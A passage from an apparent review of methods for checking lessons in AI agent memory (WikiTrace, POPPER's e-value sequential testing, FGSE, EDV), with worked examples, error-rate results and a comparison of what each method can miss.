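In the three text-based games, the agent opened a source in 22% of its runs on easy tasks and 44% of its runs on hard ones. What it read changed its plan 43% of the time. In a crafting game, for example, it found two lessons that disagreed about whether a procedure worked. The lesson that wrongly ruled the procedure out came from a failed run. The agent opened the successful run behind the other lesson, saw the procedure work, and completed the task. An agent with the same lessons but no links to their sources followed the wrong lesson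 and failed.

Access to the evidence may not explain the whole improvement. Even in runs where the WikiTrace agent never opened a source, it outperformed the agent with the lessons alone by 0.6 to 12.4 points. It also reported using fewer lessons. Unlike the other agent, it was instructed to question the lessons, which may have made it more selective.

Links seem especially useful for lessons from failures, which are harder to interpret. In the crafting game, an agent given only lessons from failed runs went wrong on 9.3% of solvable tasks without links and 7.1% with them. Lessons from failures still raised scores more than lessons from successes in both the crafting game and ScienceWorld. Ouyang and colleagues had found that most of the benefit came from successes, so which kind of lesson helps more probably depends on the tasks.

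### Adding up evidence from repeated tests

A developer who isn't convinced by one test can run more, but each extra test gives a useless lesson another chance to pass. Suppose the developer accepts a lesson as soon as any test gives a result that chance would produce only 5% of the time. If the lesson is useless, there is about a 40% probability that the developer will accept it within ten independent tests.

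*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with POPPER, a system that tests scientific claims. One example is the claim that the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, an immune system protein. The starting assumption, or *null hypothesis*, is that the gene has no such role. One agent predicts something that should be true if the null hypothesis is true, and designs an experiment that could refute that prediction. Another agent analyses the data and calculates a *p-value*, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the null hypothesis is true.

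POPPER converts each p-value into an *e-value*:

e = κ p^(κ − 1)

where κ is a number between 0 and 1. With κ = 0.5, this is 0.5/√p, so a small p-value gives a large e-value. The program multiplies the e-values together and accepts the claim once the product reaches 1/α, where α is the highest acceptable rate of false acceptance. If α is 10%, the product has to reach 10.

An e-value works like the payout from a bet against the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is true, each bet returns at most its stake on average, however well or badly the earlier ones went. A gambler who starts with £1 and keeps betting everything on these terms has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching £10. The developer can therefore check the total after every test and decide whether to continue, without raising the risk of false acceptance above 10%. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*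 (2026) explains that classical p-values don't allow this, because they depend on fixed assumptions about how the data were collected.

POPPER ran four tests of the claim about ZAP70.

| Test | p-value | e-value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the gene's protein and the interleukin-2 system interact physically? | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Does the gene's activity rise and fall with that of related genes? | 0.0088 | 5.33 | 2.67 |
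| Do variants that alter the gene's activity also affect the system? | No result | 0.5 | 1.33 |
| Do rare variants of the gene go with differences in immunity? | 0.00047 | 23.1 | 30.8 |

The third e-value is inferred from the published total of 30.78, which makes sense only if the program treated the unfinished test like a negative result. The product of the e-values then passed 10, and POPPER accepted the claim despite an unpromising start.

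The guarantee has three conditions. The null hypothesis must imply the claim each experiment tries to refute. Each p-value must be valid given everything that came before, so the agent that designs the experiments sees a dataset's column names but not its data. The decision to stop can depend only on results already obtained.

The researchers checked the error rate by shuffling data to make the claims false. With α at 10% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the model, POPPER accepted 8.2% to 10.3% of these false claims on three sets of tests. Fisher's method, an older way of combining p-values, accepted 17.3% to 31.1%. POPPER also accepted 58% to 64% of the true claims, more than any other method that kept its error rate under control.

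The condition about relevance was easily broken. POPPER has a language model discard experiments that don't bear on the claim. Removing this step raised false acceptances on one set of biology claims from 8.2% to 34.0%. Even with the full system, the weaker model Claude 3.5 Haiku accepted 78% of the false claims in that set. These models are old, but the mathematics still can't correct for an agent that runs the wrong experiment or miscalculates a p-value.

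The same approach can test whether a lesson helps. Suppose an agent attempts each task with and without the lesson, and the program counts only the tasks where the results differ. The program could multiply its total by 1.6 when the attempt with the lesson wins and by 0.4 when it loses. If the lesson makes no difference, wins and losses are equally likely, so the multiplier averages 1. Five wins in a row would bring the total to 10.5, enough to accept the lesson at α = 10%. With one loss, it would take seven wins.

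A Beta distribution estimates how often a lesson works, but it doesn't by itself limit how often a developer who keeps checking the results will accept a useless lesson.

Researchers have begun to use such tests on agents that modify themselves. *PACE* (2026) applies them to the decision to keep a change, which current systems usually base on a raw score. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) also limits the total risk of accepting a useless change over an endless series of changes, by allowing each successive change a smaller share of that risk. If every test allowed a 10% risk, the agent would eventually accept a useless change.

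### What each method can miss

The four methods test different things at different times, so their costs aren't directly comparable.

| Method | Extra work | What it depends on | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSE | Up to 80 runs per lesson, and more after narrowing | A verifier that can score every test case | Flaws that none of the cases brings out |
| EDV | Four runs per training task, a comparison and two reviews | Models that read the evidence correctly | Misconceptions the reviewers share, and problems that didn't arise in the four runs |
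| WikiTrace | About 17% more per new task than using the lessons alone | The agent's willingness to look, and a source that contains the answer | Wrong lessons that look complete and uncontroversial |
| POPPER | Several experiments per claim | Relevant experiments and valid p-values | A flaw that affects every experiment in the same way |

FGSE requires the most accurate verifier of the three, and its share of harmful lessons more than doubled when a language model served as the verifier. It also requires tasks that the agent can safely repeat. EDV and WikiTrace use existing records after the runs are over, so they are easier to use where a trial would mean sending a real payment. EDV does its extra work while it builds the memory. The researchers report that this took 1.85 times as many tokens as having an agent reflect on a single run, which is low for four runs and the reviews. WikiTrace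 does most of its checking when an agent needs a lesson, so it uses little computation on lessons that no agent questions.

FGSE would reject or narrow the earlier lesson to sort flights by listed price if a test case included a high baggage fee and the verifier counted it. EDV's reviewers could object if a fee appeared in one of the four trajectories or in the airline's rules. A WikiTrace agent could find the fee in the source run, but it would have little reason to look if the lesson had always worked. Multiplying the evidence from many bookings wouldn't help if the verifier ignored baggage fees. All four methods would accept the lesson if the fee appeared only on the customer's card statement.
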